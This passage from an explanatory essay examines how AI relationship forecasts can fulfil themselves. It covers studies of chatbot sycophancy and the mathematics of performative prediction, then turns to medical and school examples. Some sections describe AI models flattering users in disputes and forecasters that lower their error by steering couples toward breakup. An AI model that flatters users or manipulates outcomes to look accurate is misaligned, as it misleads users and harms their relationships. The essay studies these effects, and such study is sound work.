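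So roughly half of the score's apparent accuracy seems to have come from showing it to people. This is a much larger share than Jussim's argument would suggest, but strangers on a dating site are easy to influence because they know little about each other and replying to a message takes little effort. A couple who have lived together for four years know far more about each other and have far more to lose by acting on a wrong score.

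An assistant's forecast is somewhere in between. The woman knows her boyfriend well, but the assistant has only what she has told it, which is less evidence than the people in Jussim's studies usually have about each other. So if its forecast comes true, there is less reason to credit its insight.

### Flattering advice after a conflict

Researchers don't seem to have run an experiment in which a chatbot predicted that a couple would separate and then followed up with the couple. The nearest randomized evidence is about sycophancy, when AI models agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, told people that they had acted well. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people to see how this affects someone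 in a dispute.

The models approved of users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point differences across three sets of questions. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases and the forum in none, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The researchers tested the models in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so current assistants may flatter people more or less.

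In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes from the same forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight turns. Under the instructions in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite.

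Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship. For this, they agreed or disagreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
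| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already had their own view of what had happened. Willingness fell by 0.49 points, or 10%, which implies a drop from about 4.9 to 4.4. On average, people who had talked to the flattering model still leaned slightly towards making up.

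These figures also compare flattery with criticism. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize. Being less willing to repair a relationship is also not always bad. In the imagined disputes, the forum had agreed that the person was at fault, but in the live chats, the model's instructions fixed its verdict before the person described the dispute. Someone whose partner had treated her badly may have been right to feel less need to apologize.

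Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and didn't check whether anyone later made up with the other person in the dispute. Their closest measure of behaviour was a letter that people wrote to that person. In it, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering reply.

People preferred the flattering replies, trusted them more and said they were more likely to come back. Believing the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, which is worrying because participants often described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest". Many people would probably expect a forecast to be objective too, particularly if it included a percentage.

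The three experiments agree, but one team ran them all, with US participants. In a later Stanford study with a similar design, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a flattering model. Each person saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it influenced them. Because everyone talked to a flattering model, the study can't confirm the original finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship.

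It does weaken the hope, raised by Handley and colleagues' drink experiments, that warning people about the power of expectations could protect them. A user might read "I can't really predict your relationship", agree, and still be influenced by the prediction.

Flattery could also affect a relationship even when the assistant gives no advice about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) argues that these systems make people feel understood without the time and risk that it takes with another person, so human relationships may come to seem worse by comparison. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or among those who already trusted AI most. A boyfriend who needs things explained twice may seem like a poor listener compared with an assistant that never needs this, and a gloomy forecast about the relationship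 could then seem more plausible.

### How one side of the story can support a breakup forecast

Reports of chatbots damaging particular relationships, such as one from a husband who blamed ChatGPT for the end of his marriage, are still anecdotes. In *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart*, the psychotherapist Elinor Harvey reports a sharp rise over six months in clients who mention AI when they discuss their relationships. But chatbot use has been growing generally, and therapists mostly see couples who already have problems. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can also help people manage their emotions or soften a message, according to the same article. Couples who benefit from this are unlikely to see a therapist or appear in a news story because of it.

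An assistant could plausibly help cause a breakup that it predicts. Suppose a woman writes to it after her boyfriend forgets her birthday and then sulks when she mentions it. She leaves out that he drove her mother to hospital every week last month, because it has nothing to do with the argument.

Her story is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 15% of couples like them separate within a year. Suppose also that in any given month, 90% of people in those couples have an argument bad enough to tell a chatbot about, as do 60% of people in couples who stay together. After hearing about such an argument, the assistant should put the chance of separation at

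(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.6) ≈ 21%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a bad argument should change a forecast only a little if happy couples have bad arguments too. An assistant that treats the birthday as typical of the relationship will give a much higher probability.

If she asks why, the assistant has to find reasons, and it has only her complaint to draw on. It may tell her that her partner avoids responsibility and dismisses her feelings. This sounds right to her because it restates her account, but it turns one bad evening into a description of his character. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so the assistant may not suggest another explanation for his behavior.

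The reasons may then do more damage than the forecast. If the assistant had told her only that the chance of separation was 21%, she would have had little to use against him. Now she can start the next argument with "You never take responsibility" instead of "You forgot my birthday", and Gottman linked openings like the first to divorce. Her boyfriend defends himself or walks out. She tells the assistant, which now has better evidence for its forecast, though it helped create some of that evidence.

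Downey and colleagues observed part of this cycle, with no chatbot involved, in women who expected rejection. Nobody has tested the whole sequence with an assistant. Flattery could also push the forecast the other way. If the woman clearly hopes to stay, an assistant whose training rewarded agreement may predict that the couple will be fine and find reasons for that in the same story.

Buchwald, the Manhattan counselling manager, suggests that users ask a chatbot what they might be missing and how to express their feelings without assuming the other person's motives. In this case, the first question might have brought up the trips to the hospital. The assistant would still have had only her account, but it would have had better evidence for a forecast and fewer reasons to give her for leaving.

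## What happens mathematically when a forecast changes its own outcome?

Suppose an assistant calculates that a couple has a 21% chance of separating. Telling them so may raise the chance to 30%. If it tells them 30% instead, the chance may rise again, so it isn't obvious that any forecast can be right once the couple has heard it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Later work showed that if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast stays correct after people hear it. But there can be several such forecasts, and a correct one can leave people worse off than no forecast.

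### Why some forecast can usually come true

The best-known replies to Morgenstern came from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and from Herbert Simon in the same year. They asked when a public prediction could still come true, given that it can change events. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of more recent work, explains the answer with a drawing.

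A square graph can show how the announced chance of a breakup affects the chance that results. The horizontal axis is the announced chance and the vertical axis is the resulting chance, both running from 0% to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of resulting chances can't start below the diagonal, because the diagonal starts in the bottom corner, and it can't end above the diagonal, which ends in the top corner. If the curve crosses the square without a break, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced chance equals the chance that results.

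In symbols, let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when someone announces *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if

*R*(*p*) = *p*.

The difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more when *p* is at its lowest value and zero or less when *p* is at its highest, so if *R* is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once, such as both partners' feelings.

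The argument fails if the response jumps. A woman might work hard on her relationship and stay if she hears that the chance of a breakup is 50% or more, but relax and end up leaving if she hears anything lower. Every forecast for her would be wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field of that name, gives an example with the same structure. A system that kept revising its forecast to match the last outcome would alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The forecast with the lowest error would be exactly 50%, which would still be off by 50 points every time.

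Jumps in how a user responds to a forecast are a bigger problem for words than for percentages. An assistant that can only say "you'll stay" or "you'll leave" has two forecasts to choose from, and a contrary user could prove either one wrong. The response across many people is probably smoother, because they change their minds at different percentages. Even then, a correct forecast may not exist if the setting is complicated enough. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

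To find a self-consistent forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, where one exists, the forecaster must know the whole response to it, including how far people will believe it (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Each degree of belief has its own self-consistent forecast, so the right number for a trusting user may be wrong for a sceptical one. Palacio-Vera also finds that when everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even if no correct private one was possible. For example, a forecaster with no idea whether Merton's depositors would panic could be right by announcing that they would, if the depositors believed the announcement.

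### The same procedure can help one user and harm another

A simple equation shows how a forecast and its outcome can chase each other:

*y* = *y*₀ + *e*(*p* − *s*)

In this equation, *s* is what the user expects without help, *y*₀ is how she would feel with that expectation, *p* is the forecast she hears, *y* is how she then feels, and *e* is the forecast's influence. If *e* is 0.5, a forecast one point below her own expectation lowers the outcome by half a point. These numbers are invented.

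Suppose a woman is about to leave her boyfriend and expects her distress in three months to be 6 out of 10. Like most people, she is too pessimistic, and without hearing a forecast her distress would be 4. An app used by many women like her bases its first forecast on records of women who heard no forecast, so it predicts 4. Hearing a lower number than the 6 they expected reduces the women's distress to 3. The developer refits the app to these results, so it predicts 3 for the next group, whose distress is 2.5.

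A man about to move in with his girlfriend expects his satisfaction to be 8 out of 10, but without a forecast it would be 6. The same procedure gives him an honest forecast of 6, which disappoints him and lowers his satisfaction to 5.

| Round | Distress: forecast | Distress: result | Satisfaction: forecast | Satisfaction: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
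| 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The app ends up with perfect forecasts for both groups. It has also halved the women's distress and cut the men's satisfaction by a third, although the developer only fitted honest forecasts to the latest data. Both groups had expected stronger feelings than they would have had, and the app lowered their expectations, which helped the women but hurt the men.

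Setting *y* equal to *p* gives the self-consistent forecast directly:

*p*\* = (*y*₀ − *es*) / (1 − *e*)

The total change from *y*₀ is

*p*\* − *y*₀ = (*y*₀ − *s*) × *e* / (1 − *e*).

The effect therefore depends on how wrong the user's own expectation was, and it grows quickly with *e*. When *e* is 0.5, the last factor is 1, so each outcome moves by the full two-point error. When *e* is 0.25, the factor is a third, so distress settles at about 3.3 and satisfaction at about 5.3.

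An influence of 0.5 is probably high for ordinary days, since the slope between forecasts and feelings in the Australian diary study was only 0.26, and even that presumably partly reflects foresight. But those were people's own forecasts, and an assistant's might have more or less influence.

A wrong guess about *e* also produces a wrong forecast. If the app announces 2 to women who give the forecast half the weight the developer assumed, their distress is 3.

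The influence can also be negative. A woman who hears that she will cope well might make fewer plans with friends and feel worse as a result. With *e* = −0.5, her forecasts alternate between too low and too high (4, 5, 4.5, 4.75) before settling near 4.7. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses an equation of the same form for travel times, since forecasting a quick trip attracts drivers and slows the road. Suppose a route normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and the influence is −0.25. On a rainy day the app should forecast 38 minutes, because that forecast keeps enough drivers away to save two minutes.

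If the influence is greater than 1, each correction produces a bigger change than the last. With *e* = 1.5, the forecasts for the woman's distress are 4, 1 and then 0, the bottom of the scale. A forecast of 10 would also come true, because it is four points above her expectation and so raises her distress by six, to 10. Forecasts of no distress and of the worst possible distress are therefore both self-consistent for the same woman.

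### Two correct forecasts for the same couple

Breakups could plausibly work this way. A couple who hear that their chance of separating is low may shrug off an argument, but if they hear that it is high, each may start planning a life alone. The table gives invented figures for how the forecast such a couple hears affects their chance of separating. Between the listed forecasts, that chance changes linearly.

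| Announced chance of a breakup | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 30% and 90% are both self-consistent. A forecast of exactly 60% is too, but the slightest change leads away from it.

The last column is a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It counts a breakup as 1 and staying together as 0, and squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. With a forecast of 30%, the couple separate 30% of the time, for a squared error of 0.49, and stay together 70% of the time, for an error of 0.09. The average is 0.21. For any self-consistent forecast it is

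*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.09 at 90%. A system that chose between these two forecasts only for accuracy would announce 90% and triple the couple's chance of separating. Both forecasts are honest, but a likely breakup is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

In the table, a forecast of 100% has a lower expected error than either of those forecasts, at only 0.05, although it overstates the true chance of a breakup by five points. The exaggeration reduces the expected error by making a breakup more certain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that scoring rules designed to reward honest probabilities can reward forecasters for manipulating the outcome.

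Refitting replaces each forecast with the result of the last one rather than searching for the lowest error, so where it ends depends on where it starts. Forecasts that start at 55% fall to 50%, 40% and 35% on their way to 30%, while those that start at 65% rise to 70%, 80% and 85% on their way to 90%. A ten-point difference in the first forecast, perhaps due to which old records the developer had, determines whether most of these couples separate.

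*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues think procedures like refitting could be safer than optimizing the score directly, because they don't choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal. But with refitting, it would still be an accident whether the couple got the 30% forecast or the 90% one.

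### Stable models and optimal models

An assistant uses a model to turn what each user says into a forecast for that user, and researchers usually write *θ* for the model's settings. In ordinary machine learning, developers assume that the data would be the same whichever model they used. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of the data once people are using the model with settings *θ*. For a breakup app, *D*(*θ*) would describe the users, what they tell the app and how their relationships turn out.

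They then judge each model on the data that its own use produces. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*, its performative risk is the average error on those data:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The model appears twice here, once in the error and once in the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, *θ*ₛ, only has to be the best fit to the data it produces:

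*θ*ₛ minimizes E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

For the couple in the table, forecasts of 30%, 60% and 90% are all stable, and 100% is optimal. Calling 60% "stable" is slightly misleading, since refitting would move the forecast away from it after any small disturbance.

A developer can test for stability by collecting data while the model is in use and checking whether any other model fits the data better. Testing for optimality is much harder, because the data don't show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it.

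The same review distinguishes lowering the error by learning, which means fitting existing conditions better, from lowering it by steering, which means moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. For couples who have heard 30%, that forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% would have an error of 0.70. But 95% of couples who hear 100% separate, which brings the error down to 0.05. Switching from 30% to 100% therefore adds 0.49 to the error through worse learning and removes 0.65 through steering.

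Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Under their formulas, exaggerating a forecast may improve its accuracy only slightly. Suppose that if the app gave everyone an uninformative 50%, one group of couples would have a 60% chance of separating and another a 40% chance. Suppose also that each percentage point the forecast departs from 50% moves the true chance a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are about 63% and 37%, and both are correct. The optimal forecasts are 70% and 30%, which overstate the resulting true chances of 65% and 35% but lower the expected squared error only from 0.232 to 0.230.

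### When retraining settles down

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε*-sensitive if, for any two models *θ* and *θ*′,

*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε*‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

On the left-hand side, *W* is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases have to move to turn one set of data into the other. The right-hand side is *ε* times the distance between the models' settings. In the distress example, a forecast one point higher moves every woman's distress by *e*, so *ε* is the absolute value of *e*.

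The main theorem also needs two properties of the error measure. It must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a certain amount, *γ*, as the model moves away from its best fit. It must also be smooth, so that small changes in the data or the model change its slope by no more than a factor *β*. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. With squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal in the simple examples above, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. The distress forecasts satisfy this condition with *ε* = 0.5, and their distance from 2 halves each round. The couple's response violates it because, for forecasts between 50% and 70%, each additional point raises their chance of separating by two points.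 This makes more than one stable forecast possible.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one example, the error measure is a straight line instead of a curve, and retraining jumps between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly the predictions influence the data. A straight-line error wouldn't cause this problem in ordinary machine learning, where the predictions don't change the data.

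The paper also shows that if the error measure is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one, and this distance shrinks as *ε* does. When *ε* is small, a developer who retrained until the model stopped changing would have one close to the best available.

### The only stable forecast can be the least accurate

Even when retraining converges, it can lead to the worst available model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all the available models. This happens when the influence *ε* is more than half of *γ*/*β*. Retraining converges whenever *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, so it reliably leads to this model when *ε* is between those two values. The gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily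 large.

Their example is abstract, but the same thing can happen with breakup forecasts and squared error. Take couples whose chance of separating is

*R*(*p*) = 0.5 + 0.75(*p* − 0.5).

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a breakup | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 72.5% | 66.9% | 0.225 |
| 50% (eventually) | 50% | 0.250 |

Each refit brings the forecast closer to the true chance but also increases the error. Only a forecast of 50% matches the separation rate it produces, and it has the highest expected error. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would have the lowest, 0.125, and would lead 12.5% and 87.5% of couples to separate, respectively.

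Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should stop relying on retraining and minimize the performative risk directly. One of their methods first estimates how people respond to predictions, then calculates the model with the lowest error given that response. This suits a forecaster who wants only low error, but it could be bad for couples. The error is high at 50% only because nobody can tell which couples will separate, and 50% is the only forecast that would match the true probability once couples had heard it. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a forecast that differs from the true probability is a poor guide for decisions. They also point out that some self-consistent forecasts are better than others. Neither low error nor self-consistency reflects whether the couple wants to stay together.

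### From a population to one conversation

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the half-decade of research since the field began. Researchers have extended the convergence results to competing companies, gradual reactions and some non-convex error measures. Most of this work is still theoretical. Experiments mainly use invented data, or take a real dataset and add a formula for how people would react. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the data that followed each one. Doing so would be slow and expensive, and sometimes unethical.

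*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further than the 1954 result. It proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, a standard that predictions meet if statistical tests can't tell predicted outcomes from real ones across many cases, so the result doesn't guarantee a correct forecast for a single person who defies predictions.

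Outcome performativity, the branch of the theory closest to emotional forecasts, assumes that a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the facts that went into the prediction. In the survey's example, a school predicts that a student may not graduate and gives him extra help. His past grades stay the same, but his chances improve. Similarly, when a woman asks whether her relationship will last, the answer can't change the four years she has already spent with her boyfriend. Outcome performativity is also more realistic here than the basic theory, which lets people react to the model's exact settings, because she sees only the model's replies.

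Outcome performativity assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own forecast. This assumption fails for a couple if the boyfriend also asks an assistant, because his forecast can affect her outcome. A conversation also changes the evidence for later forecasts. After a gloomy reply, the woman may describe the next argument in harsher terms when she asks again.

Developers would also struggle to learn how their forecasts affect people. If an assistant gives every woman in her position the same forecast, developers can't tell from its records what a different one would have done. Retraining changes the forecast, which gives them some variation to compare. In the distress example, women who heard 4 reported 3, and women who heard 3 reported 2.5, so a forecast one point lower was associated with half a point less distress. A developer could infer that *e* is 0.5 and calculate the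 self-consistent forecast of 2 without waiting for more rounds. But this works only if the two groups were otherwise alike and the women came back to report how they felt.

The basic theory also assumes that people's reactions to a new model don't depend on earlier models. But a woman who heard "you'll feel relieved" in March will hear "you may regret it" differently in April. Some versions of the theory let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model, and retraining still converges under similar conditions. These versions describe how a whole population changes, and one woman's memory of a particular sentence may not follow the same rule.

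The theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the developer retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's model. With outcomes measured after three months, the distress forecasts would take at least nine months to fall from 4 to 2.25. By then the developer may well have replaced the model for other reasons.

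The biggest limitation of performative stability is that a stable forecast can be right on average but wrong for every person. Suppose the women using the app all expect a distress of 6 and, as before, would feel 4 without a forecast. Half of them trust the app, with an influence of 0.5, and the other half feel worse when it predicts an easy time, with an influence of −0.5. The app can't tell them apart, so it announces 4 to everyone. The trusting women then report 3 and the others report 5. The average is 4, so the model is performatively stable and retraining leaves it unchanged. But the forecast was wrong by one point for every woman, and hearing it changed each woman's distress by one point.

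## If a forecast comes true, was it right?

If the woman who left her boyfriend says she feels relieved, the assistant that predicted relief looks accurate. It may have foreseen her relief or helped cause it, but its accuracy doesn't show that she is better off either way. Better records of which forecasts came true can't resolve these questions, because a forecaster can pass demanding statistical tests while deciding the outcomes itself, and a medical model can become more accurate by harming patients. A forecast about feelings may also change the self-report used to check it. Researchers can separate many of these possibilities by randomly choosing who sees a forecast.

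### Forecasts that pass the tests

One way to check a forecaster is to look for patterns in its errors. A breakup app might be right on average but overestimate the risk for people under 30, or be overconfident whenever it forecasts 90%. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) explains a strict version of this check, which compares real outcomes with simulated ones. In the simulation, a weighted coin toss decides whether each couple separates, and the app's forecast sets the weight. The forecasts are outcome-indistinguishable if no test in a chosen set can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

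Perdomo applies this standard to forecasts that change what they predict. Let *y* be 1 if a couple separates and 0 if they stay together, let *p* be the forecast, and let *x* be what the app knows about them. Each test is a function *c*, and the forecasts pass if

|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*)]| ≤ *ε*

for every test in the set, where *ε* is a small tolerance. A test that always equals 1 only checks whether the average forecast matches the overall breakup rate. A test that equals 1 for people under 30 and 0 for everyone else checks the same thing for that group.

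The outcomes here occur after people have heard the forecasts. Perdomo proves that a developer can still find forecasts that pass the tests, without knowing how people will react. The method uses algorithms designed for a harder game, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. These algorithms keep adjusting to their past errors, so their average error on every test shrinks. The developer runs one on *n* people in turn, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one of those rules at random for each new person. With the best algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

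The random choice matters when a tiny change in the forecast can change what people do. Suppose 1,000 women react like the contrary woman in the previous section, who stays if she hears 50% or more and leaves if she hears anything lower. The app tells each woman either 50% or 49.9%, chosen at random. About 500 hear 50% and stay, and the rest hear 49.9% and leave. All 1,000 forecasts round to 50%, and about half the women leave, so the rounded forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated.

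The app would fail a test that could distinguish 49.9% from 50%, but it passes tests that change continuously with the forecast, because those give the two numbers almost the same value. The women were all alike, and the app's own random choice decided who separated, so its forecasts showed no foresight. It could have kept every couple together by announcing 50% to all of them, but then every forecast would have been off by 50 points. Perdomo notes that an observer of such data might conclude that the forecaster is "just a great predictor" and wasn't influencing anything.

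Passing the tests also makes a forecaster performatively stable. If breakups behave like tosses of coins weighted to match the announced probabilities, those probabilities are the best forecasts of the breakups. No rival rule that the tests cover can have a meaningfully lower squared error on the same data, so a developer who retrains on that data has no reason to change the forecaster.

Perdomo calls such forecasts undesirable because of their error, not because of any harm they do. In the paper's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Forecasts close to 50% pass the tests, but they explain none of the variation in what happens and have a squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have a squared error of only 0.01. If the event were a breakup, though, the 100% forecast would have a low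 error because 99% of couples separated after hearing it.

Neither standard accounts for what the couples want. The 30% and 90% forecasts in the previous section's example would both pass every test, although far more couples separated after hearing 90%.

### A medical model that improves by doing harm

Medicine has a clearer example, because survival is easier to measure than relief. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. A model built on past records predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing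 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who don't.

The example has no survival rates, so the table uses invented rates for 100 patients of each kind. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

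| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's accuracy rises because the two groups have moved further apart.

A helpful policy can also lower the AUC. Suppose another hospital has never used radiotherapy, so its survival rates match the second row. It uses the same kind of model to find the patients with the worst outlook and treats them. Twenty more patients survive, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who looked only at AUC would scrap this policy and keep the harmful one.

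A calibration check would flag the model at the first hospital, where it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But it would also flag the model at the second, where it predicted 20% and 40% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatment that affected outcomes. Their proof covers a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups.

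Retraining would stop the alarm at the first hospital without helping anyone. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would still leave them untreated.

A rule based on predictions can also keep people from noticing when the facts change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival of less than 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would receive ECMO. An assistant could make a similar mistake by suggesting couples therapy only to couples it expects to last. If therapy helps struggling couples most, some couples who could have stayed together would separate, and their separations would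 make the assistant's forecasts look more accurate.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a prediction did any harm. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a coma patient whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. He dies, but he might have died anyway. Mertens calls the prophecy "transformative" if it changed the outcome and "operative" if it changed only how the outcome came about, and argues that the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. The prediction comes true either way, so the doctors can't learn from the outcome that they may have been wrong. Likewise, a woman who leaves her partner because an assistant predicted a breakup can't learn from the breakup that the prediction may have been wrong.

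Even a calibrated forecast that nobody has acted on yet doesn't show which action would help. An example in *2-Step Agent* (2026) also applies to breakups. Suppose people's mood a month after a breakup is usually one point higher than their starting mood would suggest. This could be because they talked about the breakup more than people normally discuss their problems, and talking helps. Or it could be because they talked about it less, and talking makes people feel worse. The same forecast would be calibrated in both cases, but "talk to your friends about it" would be good advice only in the first.

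### Forecasting or steering?

Schools face the same conflict when they intervene to prevent what they predict. Many US school districts use early-warning systems to find students who may not graduate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) points out that if a school helps those students and they graduate, the warnings will look wrong. A district that judged its system by accuracy alone might then abandon a system that had helped students graduate.

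Kim and Perdomo express the two aims as different penalties. If *y* is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ* is the prediction, a forecaster tries to minimize (*ŷ* − *y*)². Someone who only wants students to graduate minimizes 1 − *y*, which doesn't include the prediction. Developers normally have to choose one penalty before they train a model. Kim and Perdomo instead propose a single predictor for many aims. For each person, it estimates the chance of the outcome under every action the decision-maker could take. The decision-maker then chooses an aim and takes the action with the lowest expected penalty.

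The table adapts one of their examples to relationships, with invented numbers. Half the women respond well to encouragement and half distrust it.

| | Chance of staying after a hopeful forecast | Chance of staying after a gloomy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Women who trust encouragement | 70% | 30% |
| Women who distrust it | 30% | 70% |

Someone who wanted the couples to stay together would give hopeful forecasts to the first group and gloomy ones to the second, while someone who wanted them to separate would use the same table to do the opposite. The predictor makes either aim easier to achieve, but it can't be used to decide which aim is right.

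The pattern in this table is also easy to miss. Half the women in each group stay, and so do half of those who hear each forecast. A model that adds the separate effects of group and forecast, as ordinary logistic regression does, would therefore predict a 50% chance of staying for everyone.

Kim and Perdomo prove that a suitable predictor exists and that a developer can learn it without modelling people's reactions exactly. But their method needs data in which what each person received was randomly assigned. They also assume a limited number of possible actions, a yes-or-no outcome, and actions that affect the outcome but not the facts about the person. An assistant can word a reply in countless ways, and relief comes in degrees, so to use the method a developer would have to group replies into types and record relief as a yes or no.

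A conditional forecast avoids some of the conflict by leaving the choice of action to the listener. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and the distancing keeps infections low. Otherwise they do nothing, and infections soar. Every unconditional forecast is therefore wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do. Similarly, an assistant could correctly tell the contrary woman that she will stay if she works on the relationship and leave if she doesn't.

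This works only if the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing what she does. "If you leave, you'll feel relieved" may not meet that condition, because expecting relief could change how she feels after she leaves.

### When the person is the measuring instrument

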